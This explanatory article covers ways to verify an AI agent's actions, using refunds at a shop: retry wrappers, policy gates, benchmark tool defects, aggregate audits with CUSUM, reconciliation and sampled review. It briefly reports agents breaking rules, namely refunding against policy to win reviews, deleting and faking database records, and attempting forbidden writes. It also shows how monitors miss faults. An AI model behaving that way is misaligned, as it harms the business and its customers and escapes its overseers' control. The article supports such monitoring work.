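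Mansoor and colleagues tested the wrapper in a simulation with a small Google model, Gemini Flash-Lite. In one task, the agent had to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message. In the other, it had to record an invoice. At the high fault level, a call had a 35% chance of timing out after the server received it, a 25% chance of a delayed update, a 15% chance of partial success and a 10% chance of a conflict with another change. At the low level, each of these faults had a 2% to 5% chance. The researchers ran each method 25 times on each task and fault level, for a total of 300 runs.

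| Task | Faults | Duplicates, plain retry | Duplicates, wrapper | Success, plain retry | Success, wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activate customer | Low | 20% | 0% | 92% | 100% |
| Activate customer | Medium | 44% | 16% | 84% | 100% |
| Activate customer | High | 72% | 20% | 64% | 100% |
| Record invoice | Low | 32% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Record invoice | Medium | 52% | 16% | 96% | 96% |
| Record invoice | High | 76% | 20% | 96% | 100% |

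Duplicates fell in every row. With only 25 runs per cell, the reductions for customer activation at low and medium fault levels could be due to chance (p = 0.0502 and 0.0622), although the paper at one point calls the benefit significant in all settings. The comparison also favors the wrapper, because the researchers told the plain agent to retry without checking and to use no keys.

At the high fault level, the wrapped agent activated the customer successfully in all 25 runs, which is odd because five of those runs had a duplicate side effect. The postcondition printed in the paper may explain this, since it tests only the customer's status and activation date. A customer who was sent two welcome messages would therefore pass.

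A separate experiment on customer activation, with medium faults, compared three versions. Plain retries succeeded in about 58% of runs and produced duplicates in 42%. An agent that checked the state but never retried did better, at 80% and 20%, and the full wrapper came between them, at 72% and 28%. The paper doesn't report whether the check-only agent and the full wrapper differ by more than chance. But if checking accounts for most of the improvement, the shop could reasonably leave retries of missing refunds to staff.

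The full wrapper had succeeded in every run of the same task at the same fault level in the main experiment. Mansoor and colleagues attribute the drop to a different configuration, which suggests the exact rates depend heavily on the setup.

### Where the expected state comes from

The tests on order 1182 assumed that a $40 refund on that order was correct. The harness can most easily get the order number and amount from the agent's own tool call, but then a pass only shows that the payment system did what the agent asked. If the agent enters 1128 by mistake, the harness looks for a refund on order 1128, finds one and passes it. A read-back check would also have passed the deletion at PocketOS.

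Such a check still catches missing, duplicated and partial refunds. To catch an agent's mistakes, the harness has to get the expected values from somewhere else.

| Source of the expected state | What a pass shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's tool call | The payment system carried out the request | The agent entered the wrong order or amount |
| The customer's message | The customer got what they asked for | The shop didn't owe them a refund |
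| The shop's written policy | The shop's rules allowed the refund | The customer wanted a different item refunded |
| A plan that a person approved | The refund matches the approval | The person made a mistake, or the facts have changed |

Software can easily compare an order number in a customer's message with the one in the tool call. A description such as "the lamp I bought last week" needs interpretation, and a second model may misread it in the same way as the agent. Customers can also be wrong or dishonest, so the monitor also needs to check the action against the shop's own data.

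*Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026), an essay that applies ideas from programming languages to agents, uses refunds to illustrate a policy check. Before the agent can issue a refund, the monitor needs evidence that the order exists, the item is eligible and has been returned, and the amount is valid, along with any confirmation the policy requires. When the agent tries to refund $127 on an order whose return status is "not_shipped", the monitor blocks the call because the status must be "received", and the agent asks about the return instead. The essay doesn't measure how well this design works.

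Evidence can also go out of date, so Barke and Murali want the monitor to require a fresh check before the agent acts. An approval can go out of date too, for example if a colleague refunds the order by phone after a manager approves the refund.

Approved plans would still give the shop its clearest statement of what should happen, because a person has fixed the order, the amount and the recipient. But approving 2,000 refunds a day at one minute each would take more than 33 hours of work, so the shop might require approval only for large refunds. ThinkingBox avoids this problem because its developers could write the correct final state for each of its 507 tasks in advance.

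### Checking policy before the write

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested policy checks on the airline tasks in tau2-bench. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, even if the written policy forbids it. In 78% of the tasks that OpenAI's GPT-4o mini failed, the final database was wrong even though no tool had returned an error.

The researchers put gates between the agent and the tools. A gate is a short program that takes the tool's name, the values in the call and the current database, then allows or rejects the call. It makes no changes and uses no language model. When it rejects a call, the agent gets the reason and can try something else. If the gate crashes, the call goes ahead.

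Four gates raised GPT-4o mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0% over 50 tasks with five attempts each. The agent completed 26% of the tasks in all five attempts, up from 8%. Of the 31 additional successes, 25 were on the 26 tasks where a gate had rejected something. With new random seeds and 15 attempts per task, the success rate rose from 30.8% to 43.1%.

The gates varied a lot in quality. One that checked whether a booking was eligible for cancellation blocked 161 calls, all correctly. A baggage gate blocked 42 calls, but 40 of those were writes that the correct solution required. Reddy and colleagues credit the cancellation gate with nearly all of the gain. However, when they removed it from a version with five gates, success fell by only 2 points, and removing any of the other four raised it. These figures don't show how much of the gain came from the cancellation gate.

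The researchers also developed and tested the gates on the same set of tasks, so performance on new tasks could be worse. Part of the gain may come from the reasons the gates returned, which alerted the agent to a rule it had overlooked.

GPT-5.2, a more capable model, also improved, from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers didn't repeat this test, and the confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points. The gates rejected calls in 43 of GPT-5.2's 250 runs, so even this model attempted writes that the policy forbade.

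Gates can check only rules that depend on the database and the values in the call. The shop could write gates for "within 30 days", "no more than the customer paid" and "not already refunded". It couldn't write one for "the lamp arrived broken" unless somebody had inspected the lamp and recorded the result. A gate also can't apply a rule such as "be generous to loyal customers", because that needs judgement.

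A user's false claims are unlikely to get past a gate when the data are enough to show whether an action is allowed. In one airline task, the user gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with gates handled this correctly in all 16 attempts, while agents without gates did so in at most one of 16. The gate read the booking from the database, so the false information did not affect the result.

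A gate blocks a forbidden refund before the money is sent, whereas a read-back check detects it only afterwards. But the gate runs before the payment system acts, so it would miss every allowed refund that then gets stuck or duplicated. A false alarm from a read-back check wastes a few minutes of staff time, while one from a gate withholds money from a customer who is owed it.

A gate that blocks a bad action doesn't complete the task. On one airline task, the agent kept running into the same rejection and failed all five attempts. Gates are also redundant where tools enforce their own rules. On eight retail tasks with such tools, adding gates took successes from 40 of 64 to 37 of 64. That difference could be chance, and it came largely from a bug in the gates.

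*StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) checks before execution whether the files and software that a coding agent refers to exist. On 2,508 actions, 94% of the calls it flagged were faulty, and a check took a median of 1.5 milliseconds. When it can't decide, it lets the call through. Most of the calls it stops would have produced an error message anyway, so it mainly saves time. It wouldn't catch a $40 refund on the wrong order, because the order exists.

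### When the tool or the checker is wrong

Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, compared 34 tools from four agent benchmarks with the tools' documentation. They confirmed defects in seven cases and another defect in how one benchmark grades its tasks.

MedAgentBench tests agents on simulated patient records. When an agent tries to change a record, the environment checks the format of the request and returns the message "executed successfully" without changing the record. The developers describe this simplification in their paper, but the agent has no way to know about it. The benchmark then grades the task by looking for that message. Its published success rates for these tasks, which reach 71.33%, therefore measure whether agents sent the right request.

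Comparing the final state with a reference state can also miss a fault if the same faulty code produced both. In tau2-bench, the tool that cancels a flight doesn't release the seats. The benchmark grades the airline tasks by comparing the final database with one from a reference run, which uses the same tool. Both databases have the same unreleased seats, so the comparison can't reveal the fault. The shop would have this problem if it worked out the expected state by running its own refund code on a test copy.

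Another tau2-bench tool adds data to a phone plan. Its documentation requires an active line, but that check is disabled in the code, so a customer with a suspended line can receive 40 GB and an $80 bill. Bellibatlu and colleagues built 1,120 runs that triggered this fault. The benchmark passed all of them, but failed them all after the researchers repaired the tool. None of the benchmark's reference solutions triggers the fault, so the experiment doesn't show that the fault affected any published score.

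In AgentDojo, a benchmark for agent security, at least 5 of the 25 tools that change something didn't match their documentation. According to the description of the tool for cancelling calendar events, a cancelled event no longer appears in the calendar, but the tool only changes the event's status and the calendar still lists it. A check that reads back the event's status would pass, but a check that the event is gone from the calendar would fail. Whoever writes the check has to decide which of these results the user cares about.

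Their own checker also missed most of the faults that they planted in the tools:

| Planted fault | Detected |
|---|---|
| The tool reports success but does nothing | 5 of 7 |
| The tool doesn't enforce a required condition | 1 of 7 |
| The tool ignores one of its inputs | 4 of 21 |
| The tool makes only some of the promised changes | 1 of 8 |
| The tool breaks a rule that should always hold | 0 of 8 |

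Some of the undetected cases were crashes or tests that couldn't run, and the researchers counted 33 as misses. In 29 of those, they had written a condition that covered the fault, but none of their test calls exposed it. Some of these planted changes may have had no effect. The frame condition was also difficult to express because the checker's language couldn't exclude a single record. "No other reservation changes" would have conflicted with the intended change to one reservation, so the researchers used a weaker condition.

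The checker raised few false alarms. All 25 of its flags on planted faults were correct, but it also flagged two of five harmless cases designed to look suspicious. In one, a call set a passenger's bag count to the number already on the booking. Nothing changed, so the checker reported that the tool had ignored the input.

The shop can test its own read-back check in the same way, using a copy of the payment system that moves no real money. Staff could make the copy drop one refund, pay another twice and send a third to the wrong card, while returning HTTP 200 each time, and then count how many of these errors the check reports. They should also include some correct refunds that arrive late, since these are most likely to cause false alarms.

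## What do aggregate outcome metrics reveal?

Read-back checks and policy gates cover one refund at a time. In an aggregate audit, the shop compares a total, average or rate over many refunds with a baseline (the value it would expect if everything worked) and investigates if the gap is too large to be chance. Ten wrong refunds among 2,000 barely change these figures.

### Choosing what to measure

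The outcome data has to come from a source other than the agent. If the payment system pays ten refunds twice, the refunds in the agent's log still total $80,000, while the payment ledger shows $80,400.

A system's own checks can be just as uninformative. Boston, Hanson and colleagues tested an agent that examines documents for a financial audit (*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, 2026). One of the agent's built-in checks was supposed to compare each document with related ones, but a defect kept it from receiving any, and it reported "pass" every time. Its pass rate would have stayed at 100% however many errors the documents contained.

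If the ledger records a double payment as two entries of $40, the average entry is still $40 and only the number of entries rises. The shop can avoid this problem by dividing the total paid by the number of returned items. The total alone isn't enough to identify double payments, because ten more ordinary returns would also add $400.

### How many refunds it takes

The number of refunds an audit needs depends on how far the errors move the average and how much refunds vary anyway. Chalmers' *Calculation of sample sizes with normal distribution as a model*, a university handout, gives the formula for comparing a mean with a known baseline:

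n = (z₁ + z₂)² × σ² / Δ²

Here n is the number of refunds, σ is the standard deviation of a single refund ($60) and Δ is the change in the mean. The z-values come from the normal distribution. A 5% chance of a false alarm gives z₁ = 1.96, and an 80% chance of detecting a real change (the test's power) gives z₂ = 0.84. Their sum is 2.8.

Suppose the payment system pays ten of the 2,000 daily refunds twice. That adds $400 a day, or $0.20 per refund, so:

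n = 2.8² × 60² / 0.20² = 705,600

At 2,000 refunds a day, this takes 353 days, and the shop loses about $141,000 in the meantime.

| Refunds paid twice | Rise in the mean | Refunds needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 2,000 a day | $0.20 | 705,600 | 353 days |
| 200 of 2,000 a day | $4.00 | 1,764 | Less than a day |
| 10 of 100 a day in one segment | $4.00 | 1,764 | 18 days |

Because the formula squares Δ, detecting a shift 20 times smaller takes 400 times as many refunds. Auditing the average is therefore very good at finding a fault that affects one refund in ten, but nearly useless for finding a fault that affects one in 200.

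The calculation generously assumes that the shop knows the true baseline and standard deviation, that refunds are independent, that the doubled ones are of average size and that nothing else changes. If the shop has to estimate the baseline from an earlier period of the same length, each period needs twice as many refunds, or about 706 days before the fault and 706 days after it. In practice, the shop would never find the ten double payments this way, because $0.20 is only 0.5% of $40, and a price rise of half a percent during the year would look exactly the same.

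### Looking at one segment

The last row of the table shows a more hopeful case, in which all ten errors fall in a segment of 100 refunds a day, such as refunds to gift cards. The mean in that segment rises by $4, and the audit takes 18 days. This assumes the segment's refunds have the same mean and standard deviation as the rest.

It also assumes that the shop picked the right segment. If the shop divides its refunds into 20 segments of 100 and tests each at the 5% level, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm when nothing is wrong. The usual remedy is to divide the 5% by 20 and test each segment at the 0.25% level. Each segment then needs about 3,360 refunds, or 34 days, which is still about ten times faster than auditing all refunds together.

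Splitting refunds into segments doesn't help if the errors are spread evenly. If one in every 200 refunds is paid twice in each segment, every segment's mean rises by $0.20, and the rise is harder to detect because each segment contains fewer refunds.

### When the total doesn't move

Suppose instead that the payment system sends ten refunds a day to the wrong customers. The shop still pays out $80,000 for 2,000 returns, so the total, the average and the number of payments all stay the same. Since Δ is zero, these metrics can't detect the error, however many refunds they cover.

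Errors can also offset each other. If the payment system pays five refunds twice and never pays five others of the same size, the total is again $80,000. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes a coding agent that deleted 1,206 executive records from a database and created 4,000 fake user records. A combined count of the records would have gone up, which could have hidden the deletions.

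The number of complaints may reveal problems that the total misses. Suppose the shop normally gets 40 complaints a day about refunds, and that complaints arrive independently, which makes their variance about equal to their mean. If all ten customers who are missing their money complain, the same formula gives 2.8² × 40 / 10², or about three days. If only half of them complain, it gives about 13 days. But customers who are paid too much rarely complain, so this metric would miss the double payments, and the shop needs to track both complaints and the total.

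The spread of the payments can also change when their average doesn't. If the payment system paid 100 refunds twice each day and skipped another 100, the average would stay at $40 but the standard deviation would rise from $60 to about $64.

### The case against averages

Boston and colleagues argue that averages create false confidence. An average works well when tasks are alike, scores are reliable and the correct answer is available, but in their view none of these conditions holds for agents in fields such as auditing and health care. A system with a mean accuracy of 87% may be reliable on routine cases and fail unpredictably on complex ones, where mistakes are most serious. Routine cases dominate the average because they are more common.

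They also propose tracking variance. Their monitors measure things like how completely the agent extracted the data from a document, then express each result as a z-score, the number of standard deviations from the mean. The monitors compare a document with the others in the same run, or a run with all the other runs. Most flag a result more than two standard deviations from the mean.

To test this, Boston and colleagues made up sets of ten accounting documents for 120 fictional companies. For 100 companies, the agent processed one clean set and one with a planted error, such as a wrong total or a mismatched quantity. For the other 20, it processed only a clean set, for a total of 220 runs. They expected variance to separate the runs with errors from the clean ones.

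The monitors fired in the same pattern whether or not a run contained a planted error. The agent had a known defect that made it read every document as an invoice, and one monitor flagged the results about 46 times in every run. Boston and colleagues conclude that developers have to fix such basic defects before monitors can detect errors in individual tasks. This seems right for a defect that affects every document equally, though they tested only one system.

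The same result counts against using variance as an alarm. The invoice defect was serious, but the number of flags it produced hardly varied from run to run, with a standard deviation of 1.0. Variance helped to distinguish this constant fault from intermittent ones after the monitors had flagged them, but a constant fault, such as ten wrong refunds every day, doesn't show up as variance.

The paper also reports that its rules for ranking findings by severity reduced 10,453 findings to 243 that needed human attention. However, Boston and colleagues acknowledge that 220 of the 243 came from hidden files that macOS had added to the test data, which raised a monitor's expected count from 10 documents per run to 20. The paper offers no separate evidence that the remaining 23 serious findings were real failures. Its case against averages is persuasive, but the experiment doesn't show that variance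 can be used to find errors that don't show up in averages.

### When the baseline moves

A change in case mix, meaning the kinds of refund the shop handles, can look like a fault. Suppose 1,800 of the daily refunds are for small items at $20 and 200 are for furniture at $220. The average is $40 and the standard deviation is $60, as in the running example, but all the variation comes from the mix of products. If two more customers return furniture and two fewer return small items, the total rises by $400, which is as much as ten double payments would add on average.

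The shop can reduce this problem by auditing each product category separately. In this simplified version, every refund within a category is the same, so even one refund paid twice would stand out. Real prices vary within a category, but much less than across the whole shop, so it makes sense to remove the expected variation before collecting more data.

A new returns policy affects every category, as do the weeks after Christmas. The shop could account for such changes by continually updating its baseline, for example to the average of the last 30 days. But if the ten double payments continue, they become part of the baseline within a month and the difference disappears from the chart. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) reports simulations of agents that learn from each other. Fixed baselines raised false alarms as the agents adapted, while moving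 baselines mostly missed a slow attack.

A baseline from before the agent's launch does not include the agent's errors, but it goes out of date. The shop could keep both baselines and investigate when the difference between them grows.

Some outcomes also arrive late. A customer may not notice a missing refund until the next card statement comes, so complaints about refunds from 1 March may still be arriving in April. This makes the most recent days look better than they were. The shop can compare days fairly by counting only the complaints that arrive within a set period after each refund, such as 30 days, but this can delay detection by up to 30 more days.

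### Adding up small excesses with CUSUM

The 353-day calculation assumes one test at the end. If staff ran the same test every evening and stopped at the first significant result, they would get a false alarm much more than 5% of the time, because each evening is another chance for one. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) argues that deployed language models need methods designed for this kind of repeated checking. The article reports no experiments, but it describes the general rule, in which the monitor updates a statistic after each outcome and raises an alarm the first time the statistic passes a threshold.

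The simplest such chart has limits three standard deviations above and below the baseline. According to SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*, a help page for statistical software, this chart raises a false alarm once every 370 observations on average. If the shop handles exactly 2,000 returns each day, its daily total has a standard deviation of about $2,683 (60 × √2,000), so the limits are about $8,050 above and below the $80,000 baseline. An extra $400 a day shortens the average time to an alarm only from 370 days to about 333.

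A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, carries small excesses over from one day to the next. iTeh Standards' *Control charts*, a summary of an international standard, describes the principle as subtracting a reference value from each observation and adding up the differences. JMP's *CUSUM Control Charts* (2021) recommends the method for small shifts and gradual drift. To detect a rise, the shop calculates:

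Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ₀ − k)

Here xₜ is the total for day t and μ₀ is the baseline. The allowance k, usually half the shift the shop wants to detect, keeps ordinary variation from building up in the sum. The sum never falls below zero, so a run of low totals can't offset a later rise. The alarm goes off when S exceeds the threshold h.

Suppose the payment system starts issuing 60 duplicate refunds a day, which adds $2,400 to the daily total. The shop sets h to $11,000 and k to $1,200, so each day it subtracts $81,200 from that day's total and adds the result to the running sum. The totals in this table are invented.

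| Day | Total paid | Total minus $81,200 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $79,100 | −$2,100 | $0 |
| 2 | $82,900 | $1,700 | $1,700 |
| 3 | $84,300 | $3,100 | $4,800 |
| 4 | $80,600 | −$600 | $4,200 |
| 5 | $83,700 | $2,500 | $6,700 |
| 6 | $84,100 | $2,900 | $9,600 |
| 7 | $82,800 | $1,600 | $11,200 |

The alarm goes off on day 7, though no single day came close to the simple chart's upper limit of $88,050. The simple chart would take about 57 days on average to detect this fault.

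SigmaXL's *Tabular CUSUM* notes that a lower threshold detects small shifts sooner but raises more false alarms. A standard approximation for normally distributed totals gives these averages for the shop:

| Threshold | Time between false alarms | Delay with 60 double payments a day |
|---|---|---|
| $8,000 | 90 days | 7 days |
| $11,000 | 263 days | 9 days |
| $14,000 | 738 days | 12 days |

Raising the threshold from $8,000 to $14,000 lets double payments continue for five more days, which costs the shop $12,000, but it reduces false alarms from about four a year to one every two years. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much staff time each investigation takes.

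The shop can also tune the chart for only ten double payments a day by setting k to $200 and h to about $32,000. It would then get a false alarm about once a year and detect the fault after 98 days on average. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 353 days for the other test, which has an 80% chance of finding the fault by then and a much smaller risk of a false alarm. The 98 days is only an average, and some faults would take far longer to detect. Both calculations are also valid only if the baseline stays stable for months.

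### Adding up the steps of one run

CUSUM can also monitor a single run, as in Dubey (2026), *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*. At each step, the monitor records the agent's text, the model's uncertainty about its words, and details of the action, such as how long it took. A small network trained only on healthy runs predicts the next step. The monitor measures how far the real step is from the prediction and adds up these differences with a formula like the shop's. It sets the alarm threshold using other healthy runs. With a false-alarm budget of 5%, the threshold is the level that 5% of those runs exceed at some point.

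Dubey's chart adds up unusual behaviour instead of money, so it can flag a run while the agent is still working, but only if the failure changes how the agent behaves. Dubey tested the monitor on nine sets of real agent runs with planted faults. It caught between 48% and 100% of the runs in which an agent got stuck in a loop, depending on the set, but at most 20% of those in which the agent received the wrong document. Dubey concludes that a plausible wrong value can't be detected from these signals without an outside reference. If a refund got stuck in a queue after a normal conversation, Dubey's sum would stay flat, although the missing money would eventually lead to complaints.

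CUSUM also needs time to build up evidence, and a run may be too short. Dubey applied the monitor to 1,882 runs collected by other researchers, in which 61% of the failed runs ended within three steps of the first error. At the 5% budget, it detected only 4.8% of the failed runs, about as many as flagging one run in 20 at random. It still ranked failed runs above healthy ones fairly well (an AUROC of 0.745), so the threshold was part of the problem. A refund takes only a few calls, so the monitor would have just as little evidence.

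Changing the model also affects the two charts' baselines differently. When Dubey calibrated the monitor on one language model, Qwen 2.5, and used it on another, Llama 3.1, the monitor flagged 75% of healthy runs and its AUROC was 0.527, close to guessing. Recalibrating it on healthy Llama runs raised the AUROC to 0.885. The shop would therefore have to collect new healthy runs whenever it changed models. Its chart of refund totals could keep the old baseline, because the correct refund for a $40 lamp doesn't depend on which model issues it.

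A simple code check did better than the statistical monitor in one direct comparison. The check recalculated the total in the agent's answer from the tool results. It caught 60% of failures and raised no false alarms in 63 correct runs, while the monitor caught 54% and flagged 11 of the 63. At that rate, the monitor would flag about 350 correct refunds a day at the shop. Dubey wrote the check after looking at failures in those runs, but on runs collected later it still caught 54% of failures and raised no false alarms in 64 correct runs.

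The main advantage of an alarm during a run is that the harness can still act on it, whereas an alarm based on a monthly total comes after the payment system has sent the money. Dubey took 55 wrong runs that the code had flagged, returned each to an earlier step and told the agent which check had failed. This corrected 45% of them, compared with 16% when the agent simply tried again.

### Failures that only outcomes reveal

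In some failures, every individual action succeeds. *Preventing agentic AI drift* (Amla, 2026) describes a customer service agent that gave a customer a refund against company policy and then got a glowing public review. The agent began granting refunds more freely, in effect pursuing good reviews at the company's expense. Amla works for Kyndryl, which sells services for managing AI, and doesn't name the business or give any figures, so this is only an anecdote. If it happened as Amla describes, a read-back check would have passed every refund.

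Suppose the shop gets 2,500 refund requests a day and its agent normally grants 80% of them. If the share rises to 84%, the shop pays $4,000 a day for 100 more refunds. A yes-or-no outcome with a share of p has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.16 here. The formula gives 784 requests to detect the rise, which is less than a day's worth. A policy gate would stop the extra refunds that broke a fixed rule, but not the ones that depend on judgement.

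A metric is a poor check on an agent that might be pursuing it. If the shop tracked only customer satisfaction, for example, the agent's change in behaviour would look like an improvement.

Actions that are acceptable one at a time can also add up to harm. Huang argues that people approve tasks and systems approve single operations, but consequences appear only in the outcome. A record of 47 approvals doesn't show their combined effect. At the shop, the agent might be allowed to give any unhappy customer a $5 voucher. At 400 vouchers a day, this would cost $730,000 a year. A chart of weekly voucher spending would show the problem immediately.

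OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a real failure that nobody had specified. Starting with GPT-5.1, its models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. One goblin in an answer was harmless, so a judge reading that answer would have had no reason to flag it. The habit became obvious only across many answers. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after GPT-5.1's launch.

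An aggregate audit doesn't require a definition of a correct answer, but someone must choose what to measure. For example, according to Tech Edition's *ChatGPT develops a goblin obsession after OpenAI tweaks personality settings* (2026), a safety researcher had asked OpenAI to include "goblin" and one other word in an analysis of the chatbot's verbal habits. But one broad metric, such as dollars paid per return, can reflect many faults that nobody listed.

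### Finding the cause

An alarm on a total shows that something changed, but not what. If the average refund rises by $4, the cause may be the agent, the payment system, a price rise, a batch of faulty lamps or a group of fraudsters. Xie lists a similar range of causes for language models, including changes in users' prompts, the model, its tools and its safety policies. The responses Xie suggests include an audit, human review and switching off the affected feature. The shop could start any of these before it knows the cause.

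OpenAI found the source of the goblin mentions by dividing ChatGPT's responses into segments. The optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, a rate per response about 78 times that of the rest. The Decoder reports that training for this personality had accidentally rewarded metaphors about creatures. The cause was fairly easy to isolate once OpenAI looked at that setting, but it took months to do so. According to Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us*, the company apparently wasn't too concerned about the first count and analysed the mentions again only around March, when they had risen further and users were complaining.

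Causes can also be disputed. After several serious outages of Amazon's retail website in one week, internal documents described a "trend of incidents" linked to changes made with generative AI, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. Amazon replied that only one incident directly involved AI tools, and that an engineer had caused it by following bad advice that an agent had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Counting outages can't determine whether this was an AI failure, because that depends on how one classifies the engineer's decision.

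If the shop suspects a new version of the agent, it could get clearer evidence from an experiment that randomly sends half of its returns to the old version and half to the new one. Price rises and changes in the mix of cases then affect both groups alike. Detecting a $4 difference takes about 3,528 refunds in each group, or four days. If refunds are too high in both groups, the new version probably isn't the cause, and the payment system becomes a more likely one. The shop would still have to match payments with returns one by one to find out which customers it had paid twice.

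## What do reconciliation and sampled reviews add?

Accountants have long used two methods that fall between checking each action and auditing totals. In a reconciliation, the shop matches the agent's refund log with the payment provider's ledger, entry by entry. In a sampled review, a person examines some of the refunds closely and uses them to estimate how many of the rest are wrong. Reconciliation can cover all 2,000 refunds a day, but it only tests whether the two records agree. A reviewer can also judge whether the shop owed the customer the money, but has time for only a small share of the refunds.

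### Matching the log with the ledger

Suppose the agent logs five refunds in a few minutes, each with a reference number that also appears in the ledger.

| Reference | Agent's log | Payment ledger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | $40 to card 4417 | $40 to card 4417 | Match |
| R2 | $25 to card 9032 | Nothing | Missing |
| R3 | $25 to card 5518 | $25 to card 5518, twice | Duplicated |
| R4 | $60 to card 2206 | $60 to card 7741 | Misdirected |
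| R5 | $15 to card 3380 | $15 to card 3380 | Match |

Three of the five refunds are wrong, but both records contain five payments and add up to $165. Accountants call a sum used to check one record against another a control total. The missing refund alone would lower the ledger's total to $140, and the duplicate alone would raise it to $190. Comparing the totals would catch either error by itself, but here the two cancel out. The misdirected refund doesn't change the total.

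The shop could also compute a hash total, which is accountants' term for the sum of a field whose total has no meaning of its own. The card numbers add up to 24,553 in the log and 26,574 in the ledger, so the records must differ, but the shop would have to match the entries to find where.

The program has to match log entries and payments in both directions, and each payment may match only one log entry. Starting from the log, it finds that R2 has no payment. Starting from the ledger, it finds a second payment for R3 with no matching log entry. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, connects the two directions with two auditing questions, whether the recorded events happened (occurrence) and whether the record includes every event (completeness). Completeness is also one of the basic objectives in GAO's *Federal Information System Controls Audit Manual*, which US government auditors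 use.

Reconciliation improves on read-back checks mainly through the search that starts from the ledger. Read-back checks only look for the effects of calls the harness has logged. If the payment system refunds a customer who never contacted the shop, no read-back check will run, but the ledger will contain a payment without a log entry. Reconciliation also happens later, so it can catch a refund that passed its read-back check but that the bank then rejected.

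### Late payments and missing reference numbers

Some entries fail to match only because they are late. If a refund takes two hours to reach the ledger and the agent works evenly around the clock, about 167 refunds will be missing from the ledger at midnight. Nearly all of them will arrive by 2 a.m. The shop should carry unmatched refunds over to the next day and report them as missing only after a deadline, as with a read-back check. It can report duplicates and misdirected payments immediately, because both entries already exist.

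The reference numbers matter even more, because if the shop matched the five refunds by amount alone, all of them would pass. The second payment for R3 would match R2, and the $60 on the wrong card would match R4. Matching by amount and card would find all three errors here, but it could still confuse two refunds to the same customer. For example, a late payment for yesterday's $25 mug could match a $25 refund that went missing today.

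The harness should create the reference number before it sends the request. If the payment provider creates the number and returns it in the response, a lost response leaves the log entry without a number in exactly the case where the agent may pay twice.

Zhao uses an invented example of an agent that sends emails for a firm to show how to handle a missing identifier. The firm's policy requires a person to approve every external email with an attachment. An auditor compares the agent's log with two records the agent doesn't write, a delivery log from the mail gateway and an approval log from an authorization server. For one email, the agent's log contains no identifier and no approval number, and the server has lost its records for that hour. Zhao calls this email "undecidable" rather than a violation, because someone may have approved it. The lost records are a separate problem that the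 firm has to fix.

### When both records agree on a wrong refund

If the agent refunds a mug that the customer bought a year ago, the log and the ledger both list $25 to the same card under the same reference number. Reconciliation passes this refund because the records agree. It also passes a refund for order 1128 that should have been for 1182, as does a read-back check based on the agent's own tool call.

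A third record can catch some of these errors. In another of Zhao's examples, the agent's log and the mail gateway both record that an email went out, but the authorization server's complete log contains no approval for it. A user had clicked to confirm in the agent's own chat window, which didn't meet the policy. The shop could compare its refunds with the warehouse's list of returned items to find any refund without a returned item.

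Starting from the warehouse's list would also reveal refunds that the agent should have issued but didn't, which leave no entry in either the log or the ledger. *AS 2315*, the PCAOB's sampling standard for audits of US public companies, makes the same point about accounts. An auditor can't find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones, but might sample shipping documents to find unrecorded sales.

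The warehouse can confirm that a lamp came back, but it may not be able to tell whether the lamp arrived broken or the customer dropped it. Someone has to read the messages and look at the photos to find out.

### How many refunds to review

Let p be the share of refunds that are wrong. A randomly chosen refund is correct with probability 1 − p, and n of them are all correct with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so:

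chance of seeing at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For this chance to reach 95%, (1 − p)ⁿ must fall to 0.05, which gives:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Refunds under review | Share that are wrong | Reviews for a 95% chance of an error |
|---|---|---|
| All refunds | 0.5% | 598 |
| Gift-card refunds, if they contain all ten daily errors | 10% | 29 |

At five minutes each, 598 reviews take about 50 hours. The shop could spread them over a month, at 20 a day, because the number of reviews needed depends on the error rate and hardly at all on the number of refunds. The PCAOB likewise lists population size as having virtually no effect on sample size unless the population is very small. But spreading out the reviews delays the discovery of an error.

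The formula assumes that the reviewer recognises every error. If the reviewer notices only half of them, the shop needs 1,197 reviews. The PCAOB calls the risk of missing errors in reviewed items nonsampling risk, because it would remain even if the auditor examined every item.

Reconciliation makes random review less productive because it removes the errors that are easy to find. If it catches seven of the ten wrong refunds, three remain among 1,993, and a reviewer would have to check nearly all of those to be sure of finding the three. The shop would do better to choose which refunds to review than to pick them at random.

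### Why it helps to sample by segment

If all the errors are in gift-card refunds, which make up 5% of all refunds, a random sample of 598 refunds will include about 30 gift-card refunds, and the other 568 can't contain an error. Reviewing 29 gift-card refunds directly gives the same chance of finding an error, while reviewing 29 refunds picked at random from the whole shop gives only a 13.5% chance.

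Usually the shop doesn't know where the errors are, but it can still draw a stratified sample by dividing the refunds into groups and choosing some at random from each. PCAOB notes that grouping similar items may reduce the sample an auditor needs. With 20 equal groups and 29 reviews in each, however, the shop would need 580 reviews, barely fewer than 598. The saving was large in the gift-card example because the shop knew where to look for the errors.

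Stratified sampling helps much more with a systematic fault, which affects every refund of a certain kind. Suppose the shop issues two refunds a day in euros and the payment system gets every one wrong. A random sample of 598 from the month's 60,000 refunds has only about a 45% chance of including a euro refund. If the shop samples by currency, reviewing one euro refund is enough. The groups therefore need to be based on things that could trigger a fault, such as the payment method, the currency or the version of the agent. Grouping won't help find duplicate refunds caused by lost replies if replies get lost at random.

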